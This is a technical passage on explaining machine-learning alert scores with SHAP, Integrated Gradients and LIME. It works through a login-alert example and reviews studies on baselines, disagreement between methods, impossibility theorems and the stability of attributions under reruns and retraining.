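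Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) met a related problem in *XU-RS*, which explains the uncertainty of language models that answer medical questions. Their baselines were other questions, cut or padded to the same length and processed with the original question's mask and positions. This can change the model's output for a baseline question, so the attributions may add up correctly but explain the wrong difference. Comparing the score at α = 0 with the score from processing the baseline question normally shows whether this has happened.

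A recording from the same pump during a healthy week, at a similar speed and load, is a more useful baseline than all zeros. For sensors, zero can mean that the machine is off rather than healthy, and the model may never have seen a pump with no vibration and a temperature of 0 °C. The healthy recording also needs to be aligned with the alert's recording. Otherwise a peak in one may line up with a trough in the other, and the attribution will partly reflect the difference in timing.

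Random noise can serve as the baseline when no suitable recording exists. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses both a zero baseline and noise with the same mean and variance as the training data to explain a model that detects depression from brain activity. The noise lacks the signal's patterns over time, so it seems better suited to finding which patterns a model uses than to showing how a machine differs from its healthy state.

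### Averaging over many baselines

Averaging attributions over several baselines reduces the chance that an important feature gets an attribution of zero. If half the baselines have b = 0 and half have b = 1, the login alert's attributions are 0.7 for failed logins and 0.15 for the country. They add up to 0.85, the alert's score minus the average baseline score of 0.15. As with SHAP, the average can hide large differences between the attributions from individual baselines, and the company still has to decide which events to use as baselines.

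Expected gradients, a method by Gabriel Erion and colleagues, does this averaging efficiently. For each sample, it draws one baseline from the training data and one random point on the line from that baseline to the alert, then averages the results over all samples. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it converges more slowly than Integrated Gradients with a single baseline. In the login model, random points slow convergence even when the only baseline is all zeros. With 50 evenly spaced midpoints, the total is off by less than 0.0001, but with 50 random points it is typically off by about 0.08. Getting the typical error down to 1% of the rise would take about 3,600 random points.

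Achara and colleagues used 512 samples for one of their language models and three sets of 1,024 for the other. In controlled examples, they found that the ranking of the inputs can be stable while the attributions are still inaccurate. A company that shows analysts the attribution values should therefore not stop sampling just because the ranking is stable.

### Other paths from baseline to alert

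The straight-line path is also a choice. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two endpoints fix the total, but the path affects how it is divided among the features. If the path to the login alert raises a first and then b, a gets 0.2 and b gets 0.7, instead of the 0.6 and 0.3 they get on the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two interchangeable features with equal values.

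The line can also pass through events that could not happen. Suppose the baseline flow has 10 packets averaging 100 bytes, for a total of 1,000 bytes, and the alert has 1,000 packets averaging 1,000 bytes, for a total of 1,000,000. The halfway point has 505 packets averaging 550 bytes, which should total 277,750 bytes, but its recorded total is 500,500. The training data contains no such flows, so the model's gradients there may mean little.

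Later methods change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important features first, to reduce noise in explanations of images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces the coarse structure of an image before the detail. On 500 images, ordinary Integrated Gradients scored between 0.16 and 0.30 on DiffID, a quality measure, depending on whether the baseline was black, average or blurred. The spectral version scored between 0.31 and 0.35. This suggests that a better path can make the baseline matter less, but tables of logins or payments have no coarse and fine detail. For most alert models, choosing a realistic baseline seems a better use of effort than changing the path.

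### Categories and embeddings

The model's output has no slope with respect to a category such as country or device type, because there are no values between one category and the next. The software has to compute attributions for the numbers that represent the category inside the model, then combine them. Google Cloud's *Use TensorFlow for explanations* gives the example of a postcode converted to a set of yes-or-no columns, and recommends reporting one attribution for the whole postcode. Uber likewise combines the attributions for a category's embedding.

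Adding up the attributions for the numbers in an embedding preserves completeness. If the three numbers in a country's embedding get 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the country gets 0.3. Some software instead reports the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm), which here is about 0.59. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by this norm but check completeness with the signed sum. The norm shows how strongly an input is involved but not whether it raised or lowered the score, so it should not appear beside attributions that add up to the total.

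The baseline for a categorical input should also be a real category, such as the user's home country. If each country has its own yes-or-no column, an all-zero baseline describes a login from no country. Even with a real category as the baseline, the halfway point between the baseline and the alert is an impossible login, for example one that is half from Norway and half from Brazil, so an analyst should treat the result with some caution. If the model has only a few inputs and most are categories, SHAP with a fixed baseline is probably the better choice because it switches directly from one category to the other.

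Categories that were absent from training need separate handling. Uber's system prevents errors by either skipping inputs with such categories or mapping them to a safe default. In an alert, though, a new device type may be the most important fact, so the explanation should mention it.

### Why ordinary tree ensembles are excluded

A decision tree's score is flat between splits, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the splits. This leaves standard software with nothing useful to average. Estimating slopes from small changes in the inputs does not solve the problem. Hentschel (2026), in *TreeIG*, tried this on a small tree whose score rose by 1.0 along the line. The estimated rise was 0 with 5 points, 1.155 with 100 and 1.008 with 1,000. For an ensemble that predicts house prices, the median gap between the estimated and actual change was still 86% of the actual change with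 1,000 points.

Hentschel instead finds every split that the line crosses and attributes each jump in the model's output to the feature in that split. This satisfies completeness exactly and doesn't require choosing a number of steps. It works for models that add up the scores of their trees, but not for classifiers that average probabilities or votes, as many random forests do.

The result can depend heavily on where the splits are. Suppose a tree has the login model's four scores at its leaves and splits at a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. The line from the all-zero baseline crosses the split on a first, which adds 0.2, and then the split on b, which adds 0.7. If the split on b were at 0.2 instead, b would get 0.1 and a would get 0.8, even though the alert, the baseline and their scores are the same. If both splits were at 0.5, the line would cross them at the same point, and Hentschel notes that there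 is no standard rule for dividing such a jump. An ensemble of many trees may even out some of these differences. Interventional TreeSHAP avoids the dependence on split positions by averaging over both orders of a and b, so it seems the better default for alerts from tree models.

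## What an attribution shows and why methods disagree

For the same login alert and the same model, with no errors in the calculation, the three methods give different numbers:

| Method | Failed logins (a) | Unusual country (b) | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all-zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.4 | How much the score rises when each input switches from its baseline value to its alert value, averaged over every order |
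| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.6 | 0.3 | How much each input adds when all the inputs rise together in a straight line from the baseline |
| LIME, very narrow kernel on raw values | 1.4 | 0.7 | How fast the score changes when an input moves slightly away from its alert value |

Each row correctly answers a different question. An analyst who wants to know why this login scored so much higher than a quiet one at home can use SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which both divide the 0.9 rise in score among the inputs. The two methods differ only in how they move the inputs from the baseline to the alert, and few analysts will have a preference. An analyst who wants to know whether a slightly lower failed-login rate would have mattered needs the slopes from LIME. Reading the slope of 1.4 as a contribution would make no sense, because the score is only 1.0.

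All three rows put failed logins first, but even the order can change: conditional SHAP ranks the country highest.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) begins with interviews of 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The data scientists considered methods to disagree if they gave different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. By that standard, the three rows above agree.

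The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and three simpler gradient methods. They used enough samples for each method's results to stabilize, so random noise probably explains little of the disagreement. One model was a neural network that used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, would rate a defendant as likely to reoffend. For this model, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Methods generally disagreed more on loan applications, which had 20 features. For news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

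Part of this disagreement is predictable. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad report slopes, while the other two methods multiply slopes by the input or its change from a baseline. The figures of 1.4 and 0.6 for failed logins differ for the same reason.

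In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two conflicted. Participants chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, participants said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

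The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The answers are discouraging, although the sample is too small for a precise percentage.

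Choosing between conflicting explanations by intuition is particularly risky for alerts. The main reason to explain an alert is to find out whether its high score has a bad reason behind it. An analyst who keeps whichever explanation looks sensible may discard the one that would have revealed the fault.

Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree more, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. If the login model were 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.4b, all three methods would give 0.5 and 0.4. However, that model would also block different people. For logins from the most unusual country, it would start blocking at a failed-login rate of 0.6 instead of 0.85. The agreement is useful if the simpler model detects attacks as well as the original, which the company has to test separately.

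### Five choices that produce different attributions

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices. The login alert illustrates four of them:

| Choice | What it settles | Effect on the login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | The unused second log gets 0 from marginal SHAP but about 0.2 from conditional SHAP |
| Reference | What the alert is compared with | Starting from an equally unusual country changes SHAP's 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0 |
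| Path | How the inputs move from the baseline to the alert | Raising a first and then b changes Integrated Gradients' 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.7 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which variations count as nearby | LIME gives 0.5 and 0.4 with on/off features, but 1.4 and 0.7 very close to the alert |
| Conservation rule | What a method passes back through a network's layers | Applies only to methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation |

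Some disagreements come from faulty computation instead. Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step check to tell the two apart:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, on the same scale, with the same grouping of features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Estimate each method's numerical error by rerunning it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement between the methods only if the earlier steps reveal no difference.

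For the login alert, SHAP and Integrated Gradients use the same output, features and baseline, and both results are exact, so the gap of 0.1 comes from how the methods divide the joint effect. If the Integrated Gradients software had instead returned 0.95 and 0.475, the sum would be 1.425 instead of 0.9. This would be a computing error, which using more steps would correct to 0.6 and 0.3. Averaging the faulty result with SHAP's would hide the error.

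The check can't show which of two correct attributions an analyst should use. The company has to decide what the analyst needs to know, preferably before anyone sees the results.

### A high agreement rate in cloud security

Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) report much better agreement in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. Their system scores every action in a cloud account and restricts the session if the risk score reaches 80. They applied LIME to 500 high-risk decisions by an Isolation Forest, a model that flags unusual events. LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of these cases, which the paper calls strong evidence that its explanations are consistent.

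The paper doesn't make clear what it compared. It says its SHAP tool is incompatible with the Isolation Forest, which is doubtful because an Isolation Forest consists of decision trees. The researchers ran the tool on a different model, XGBoost, and the paper never explains where the SHAP values for the 500 cases came from. Most likely, they compared LIME's explanations of the Isolation Forest with SHAP's explanations of XGBoost. If so, the 91.4% reflects how similar the two models are as well as how similar the methods are.

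The data also made it easy for the methods to agree. All 8,500 records were synthetic, and their risk labels came from ranges of a score that is mostly a weighted sum of the eight features. Models trained or tested on such data may well rely on the same few features for most alerts. Two methods that always returned the same three features would agree perfectly, even if they gave no information about a particular alert.

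According to the formula Pandey and colleagues published, the risk score that restricts a session is a weighted sum of features plus a small term from the Isolation Forest. XGBoost does not appear in the formula, so a SHAP explanation of XGBoost does not explain the score that triggered the action. They could have explained most of the score exactly by listing each feature's weight times its value. In the paper's example of a restricted session, the three largest SHAP values (0.31, 0.27 and 0.22) are identical to the averages for those features over the whole dataset.

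Even in a well-designed comparison, LIME and KernelSHAP can give the same misleading answer, because both run the model on artificial inputs, some of which could never occur. Agreement between them mainly shows that the result does not depend on the differences between the two methods.

### The change that would clear the alert

People often read an attribution as a guide to what would have to change. The login alert clears if the failed-login rate alone falls below about 0.85 or the country input alone falls below about 0.71. Neither figure follows from the SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.4, because models with the same SHAP values can have quite different limits:

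| Model | SHAP for a and b | a must fall below | b must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.6a²b (the login model) | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.4b | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 + 0.5 × (the smaller of 2a and 1) + 0.4b | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

All three models score the baseline 0.1 and the alert 1.0. In the third, failed logins stop mattering once the rate passes 0.5, so reducing the rate from 1 to 0.6 would not change the score. An analyst who sees only the attribution can't tell which model produced it.

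The software can find these limits directly by rescoring the alert with different inputs. The login score always rises with a, so the software can repeatedly halve the range that contains the limit and find it to within 0.01 in seven rescorings. Finding changes that combine several inputs takes a wider search. For example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.85 together also clear the alert, with a score of about 0.78, although neither change would be enough by itself.

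### Causes outside the model

Sarpong and Commey list three claims they found in published applied papers. No standard attribution supports any of them without strong further assumptions. The first is that a feature caused the prediction. The second is that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. The third is that a feature with a larger attribution matters more to the underlying phenomenon, such as the disease or the fraud.

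Rescoring corrects the second claim because it shows directly how the model responds to a change in an input, but it doesn't support the third. An intruder who connects through a server in the user's home country lowers b and may avoid the block, but is still an intruder. An administrator who resets the failed-login counter also lowers the score without making the account any safer. To learn what would reduce the danger, the company needs evidence about how attacks happen, such as an experiment with a new login rule or an investigation of past break-ins.

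An attribution also does not show whether the alert is true, since the employee with an old password and the intruder guessing passwords get the same attribution.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The table of three models illustrates a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who has only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near one case. The person might ask whether the score rises or falls with a feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all. The theorem has three conditions:

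- The attribution method is complete (its values add up to the rise from the baseline) and linear, which here means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value that its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME and the plain gradient are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the person is asking about.
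- The model could be any member of a flexible class, which can combine any behaviour near the case with a simple shape made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between true and false positives than random guessing. The proof works because the attribution also depends on how the model behaves far from the case, near the baseline. For any behaviour near the case, Bilodeau and colleagues can adjust the model elsewhere to give the attribution any value. A feature can therefore have a positive attribution even if the score falls as the feature rises, or a zero attribution even if the score depends strongly on it.

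One objection is that a guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including strange ones that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond in two ways. First, they study simple one-input models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in a quarter to a half of these models.

Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. For 20 cases per network, they checked whether attributions showed both the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the gradient methods did much better on some tables, though not reliably, and no method did much better than guessing on images.

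The theorem and the experiments are a strong argument against using SHAP or Integrated Gradients for advice such as "lower this input to clear the alert". They don't show that either method divides the score incorrectly, because they concern small changes near the case, whereas both methods compare the case with a baseline that may be far away.

Restricting the model can avoid the problem. For a linear model, every method the researchers tested gives the right answer. A company can also require during training that the score never falls as failed logins rise, so that it knows the direction without any attribution. The theorem as stated does not cover tree ensembles, because their scores move in steps, but this is little reassurance because a large ensemble can approximate the same shapes.

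For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. They consider a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs, and calculate how many random queries it takes to detect whether the output changes by more than 1% when inputs change by up to 5%. When ten features vary together, about 20,000 queries detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false positives. By the same formula, the chance of detection for a single feature after n queries is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five queries also exceed 90%. Questions about one or two inputs are common for alerts, and rescoring may therefore answer them with less computation than a SHAP attribution.

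Later work sometimes misreports the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Their own theorem is about how the ranking of correlated features can reverse when a company retrains its model.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang object to the Shapley values themselves, even when the software computes them exactly. Their objection depends on a strict definition of relevance, under which a feature is irrelevant to a model's output if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose current values guarantee that output, whatever the values of the other features.

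Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four on/off features. The model outputs 1 only if feature 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, the output is 0. Holding features 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees that 0, and any set of features that guarantees it must include those three, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.17, the largest of the four in magnitude, while the others get −0.12 each.

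The calculation treats all 16 combinations as equally likely. Three of them give an output of 1, and feature 1 is off in all three. Learning that feature 1 is off therefore raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the Shapley value reflects that rise. The model uses feature 1 in other cases, so this is consistent with the rule that unused features get zero.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible model with four on/off inputs and a yes/no output, except the two that always give the same answer. In 62% of these 65,534 models, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one case. This happened in about 10% of the million or so individual cases, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such models exist for any number of inputs. These rates may not apply to trained fraud or security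 models, since most of the models checked are arbitrary patterns that no one would train.

The problem is not limited to yes/no outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a model with two inputs and four scores:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, the first one alone fixes the score at 1, yet its SHAP value is 0 and the second feature's is 0.25. Knowing the first feature raises the average score by 0.25 if the second is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is known, so the two effects cancel. Changing the baseline does not necessarily fix this. If the baseline sets both features to 0, the SHAP values are 0.5 and 1.0, so the second feature still gets more credit.

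In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that using Shapley values for explanation was fundamentally flawed. In later work, they attribute the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes properties that a value function should have. One is that a feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. One way to achieve this is to give a set of features the value 1 if holding them fixed guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. In the example with four features, feature 1 then gets 0 and the others get a third each. For the decision to block the login, failed logins and the country would get a half each, because neither guarantees a block without the other.

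After this repair, the numbers no longer divide the rise of 0.9, and they don't show how far the score is above the threshold. Proving that some features guarantee an output can also take too much computation for a large model. The standard Shapley values are still correct as averages, so a company can use them to learn how the alert differs from ordinary traffic. The repaired version is better for learning which inputs were enough to trigger the block.

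A simple precaution is to rescore the alert with other plausible values of the top-ranked feature. If the model still raises the alert at each of these values, the explanation should not present that feature as the reason for the alert. The feature may still matter in combination with others, for instance when either of two warning signs would have been enough to trigger the alert.

### Wording an explanation

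The words around an attribution can claim much more than the software computed. For the login alert:

| What the company has | Wording that fits | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 1.0 | "The model scored this login above the blocking threshold." | "Someone is attacking this account." |
| A SHAP value of 0.5 for failed logins | "Compared with a login that has no failures and comes from the usual country, SHAP assigns 0.5 of the 0.9 rise to failed logins." | "Without the failed logins, the score would have been 0.5 lower." |
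| A slope of 1.4 from LIME | "Cutting the failed-login rate by 0.01 would lower the score by about 0.014." | "Failed logins contributed 1.4." |
| A limit found by rescoring | "With the same country, the model would not have blocked a failed-login rate below about 0.85." | "A failed-login rate below 0.85 is safe." |

The claim about the score without failed logins is a natural mistake, but rescoring shows that the true drop is 0.8.

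The word "because" needs similar care. A company can fairly say "We blocked this login because of repeated failures from an unusual country" if it has checked that the model would have allowed the login without either of those features, since the sentence describes the model's decision. No attribution supports the statement "This login is dangerous because it comes from an unusual country", which is a claim about the login itself.

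The explanation should name the baseline in the same sentence as the numbers and explain the score that triggered the action, not the score of a related model. If the display lists only the top few features, it should add a line for the combined effect of the rest. Sarpong and Commey also recommend stating whether the software has changed the values for display, for example by removing minus signs or rescaling them. Without the minus signs, a feature that lowered the score can look like a reason for the alert.

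A complete note for the login alert could be quite short:

The model scored this login 1.0, and the company blocks any login that scores 0.8 or higher. A login with no failures from this user's usual country scores 0.1. Of the 0.9 difference, SHAP assigns 0.5 to the failed logins and 0.4 to the country. Neither alone would have led to a block. The score does not show who was trying to log in.

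## Testing explanations for stability and cost

Even a carefully worded explanation can mislead if rerunning the same software would give different numbers. A company can check for this and related faults with five tests. Three measure stability, or how little the attribution changes, by rerunning the explanation, changing the input slightly and retraining the model. The other two measure faithfulness, or how well the attribution reflects what the model does, by removing features and randomising the model.

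| Test | Measure | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the method with new random seeds | How far each feature's value moves between runs | Values move by as much as the gap between features | Use more samples or average several runs |
| Nudge the input without changing the verdict | Change in the attribution, compared with an ordinary rerun | The top features change although the score barely does | Smooth the explanation or the model |
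| Retrain the model | Share of retrained models that reverse the order of two features | A share near 50% | Group the features or report a tie |
| Remove top-ranked features | Correlation between attributions and drops in score | A correlation near or below zero | Check the baseline, then report rescored results instead |
| Randomise the model's weights | Similarity of the attributions before and after | The attribution hardly changes | Use another method |

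A company needs both kinds of test, because software that gave every login the same scores, 0.45 for failed logins and 0.45 for the country, would be stable only because it ignored the model. The tests should use past alerts, since explanations of ordinary traffic can be more stable. The company should set the pass marks before it sees any results.

### Rerunning with new seeds

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random sampling, so either can give different numbers for the same alert and model. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design for this reason. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), an early study of the causes, cites an experiment in which LIME coloured the regions of an image differently from one run to the next.

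To measure the problem, the company explains each alert several times, changing only the random seed, and records how much each feature's attribution moves. Patel calls this movement the seed-noise floor, because any smaller change could be noise. Across the 120 income predictions in Patel's study, age's share of the attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points between two KernelSHAP runs and 0.44 between two LIME runs. KernelSHAP also ranked the features more consistently, with a median rank correlation between runs of 0.997, compared with 0.944 for LIME (1 means an identical order).

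In this comparison, KernelSHAP ran the model on 60,000 inputs (1,500 subsets with 40 background rows each), while LIME ran it on only 5,000. Sampling noise usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so 12 times as many samples would cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5 and leave it only about 1.5 times as noisy as KernelSHAP.

Suppose five reruns on the login alert gave values between 0.42 and 0.58 for failed logins and between 0.32 and 0.48 for the country. The two ranges overlap, so a single run could put either feature first. Taking more samples or averaging the runs can fix this. Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable but no more accurate, because every rerun repeats the same error. TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same values on every rerun if their baselines and integration points are fixed, so the company learns little about them from this test.

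### Changing how the data record a feature

Organisations often store a number as a band, such as an age group or a range of failed logins. Patel tested how this affects explanations by replacing each person's age with the midpoint of its band before the model received it, without changing the model. Patel tested six versions, using three, five or ten bands with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, for example, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under about 41.

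Across the six versions, KernelSHAP's value for age changed by a median of 2.4 to 59 times the seed-noise floor. LIME's value for age changed by more than the floor in only two versions, both with three bands. The model's verdict changed for at most 5.8% of people. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the version, the verdict stayed the same while KernelSHAP's value for age changed more than it did in 95% of reruns.

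The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three were typically the same before and after. Someone using an explanation as a shortlist would therefore notice no difference, but the size of age's contribution could be materially different.

This does not make LIME the more reliable method, because its own noise was large enough to hide most of the effect, and part of KernelSHAP's response was correct. Patel proves that KernelSHAP's result here is identical to explaining the original model with the ages of the person and the background rows rounded, and an explanation should change when its input does. Any change in the score must also appear in the SHAP values, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it without changing the coefficients. LIME's median fit score stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, so it was no use as a warning.

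The company should record the bands along with the baseline. If the bands change, it should not assume that differences between earlier and later attributions come only from the alerts.

### Nudging the input

Two nearly identical alerts with nearly identical scores should usually get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned this idea into a measure in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). For an alert x, it is the largest value of

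‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

among inputs x′ close to x. Here e(x) is the attribution for x, and the double bars stand for distance. If the failed-login rate in the login alert falls from 1 to 0.99, the SHAP values fall from 0.5 and 0.4 to about 0.492 and 0.394. The attribution has moved by about 0.01, as far as the input did, so the ratio for this nudge is about 1.

The ratio has no natural pass mark, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods. On synthetic data with two inputs, LIME and SHAP explanations were both stable for a linear model but varied considerably within small neighbourhoods for a small neural network.

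*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) applied a stricter version of this test to network alerts. Tolay trained four intrusion detectors on traffic from 105 connected devices, then tested TreeSHAP explanations for the three built from decision trees. In 100 traffic records, half of them attacks, Tolay shifted nine measurements, such as packet rate, by roughly 1% of their usual spread. A shifted record counted only if its classification stayed the same and the model's confidence changed by no more than 0.05.

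| Detector | Average overlap of the top five features | Relative change, legitimate traffic | Relative change, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Single decision tree | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

Overlap is the number of features that appear in both top fives, divided by the number that appear in either. The median for XGBoost was 0.67, so a typical nudge replaced one of the five features. For the other two detectors, it replaced none. Larger nudges made the explanations for all three detectors less stable.

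The last column matters most for alerts. For every detector, explanations of attacks changed in size more than explanations of legitimate traffic did, and for the single tree they changed about six times as much. A stability figure averaged over all traffic would therefore overstate the stability of the explanations that analysts see.

A large change in the explanation can come from the model rather than the method, because the model may rely on different features on either side of a split even when its score barely moves. If the method is random, as LIME is, the company should also subtract the change that comes from rerunning it on the same input.

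Smoothing helps with genuine failures. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME, the ratio above can't exceed G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the random noise around the alert. Doubling the width halves the limit, but also makes the explanation less specific to the alert. The other option is to smooth the model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that explanations, including SHAP's, are guaranteed to be more stable near a case if the model's scores change gradually there.

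### Retraining the model

Retraining could produce a twin of the login model that reads the second log, c, wherever the original reads a. Every real login would get the same score as before, because the two logs always agree, but the login alert's SHAP values would be different:

| Model | First log (a) | Unusual country (b) | Second log (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Twin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

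Both rows are correct, but an analyst comparing explanations from before and after the retraining might think the attacks had changed.

To test whether explanations rank two features consistently, the company trains several models with different seeds or different samples of the training data and counts how often the features swap places. The flip rate is the share of models that give the less common order, so it cannot exceed 50%. Caraker and colleagues recommend starting with pairs of features whose correlation exceeds 0.5 and training five models. For each pair, they divide the average difference between the two features' attribution values by its standard error, and treat the order as unreliable if the result is below 1.96.

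The same calculation works for a single alert. Suppose five versions of the login model gave differences between a and c of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The average would be 0.1 and the standard error about 0.24. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.41, far below 1.96, so the order of a and c is clearly unreliable. With only five models, the standard statistical cut-off is 2.78, so some unreliable pairs probably pass the 1.96 rule.

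### A theorem about rankings

Caraker and colleagues prove that this problem has no perfect solution. They consider three properties that people might want from a ranking of features:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- Stable: the ranking stays the same when the company retrains the model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

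The theorem says that no ranking can have all three properties if retraining can produce models that put two features in opposite orders. The proof takes four steps, shown here with the two logs:

1. The original model gives a more credit than c, and the twin gives c more than a.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Suppose it is a.
3. A stable ranking must also put a first for the twin.
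4. A ranking faithful to the twin must put c first, which is a contradiction. Starting with c in step 2 leads to the same contradiction with the original model.

The proof is short because it assumes that two models disagree about an order, and it follows directly that no single order can match both. The result's practical importance depends on how often retraining produces models that disagree in this way.

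Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and trained 20 XGBoost models on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10%. Among the 43 datasets with 20 or more features, 93% had such a pair.

They consider 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is only slightly above 10%. However, a single pair is enough to classify a dataset as unstable, and a fairly stable pair can exceed the 10% limit by chance. They calculate that a pair with a true flip rate of 5% does so 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would count as unstable about 79% of the time if the pairs were independent. The survey shows that the problem is common, but 68% could be too high or too low.

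For two features to flip, they must be about equally important as well as correlated. In a breast tumour dataset, perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48%. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, no correlated pair was unstable.

Two of the findings raise concerns about explaining alerts. On synthetic data, 7 of 20 correlated pairs were unstable when the classes were the same size, and all 20 were unstable when one class was five times as common as the other. Most alert data are far more unbalanced than that. On the tumour data, 87% of all pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Random variation in KernelSHAP explains little of this, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the researchers kept one network and changed only the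 background rows.

### Averaging over models, and single alerts

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models and averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values. Equally important features then come out roughly tied, so the ranking is more stable but no longer orders every pair of features. On synthetic data, this reduced the flip rate within correlated groups to below 1%.

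Averaging worked less well on real data, where the flip rate for tumour perimeter and area was still about 30% after averaging 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so there was no second average to compare with the first.

The theorem and the survey concern overall rankings, which average over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are on average at least as unstable, because averaging over cases cancels some of the variation from retraining. They assume that the gap between two features is about the same for one case as it is overall, which won't be true of every alert. If a login has an extreme failed-login rate but an ordinary value for some correlated feature, most retrained models may well rank the two features in the same order.

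Their simulation of loan decisions used 25 models and five correlated measures of income, such as salary and bonus. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used.

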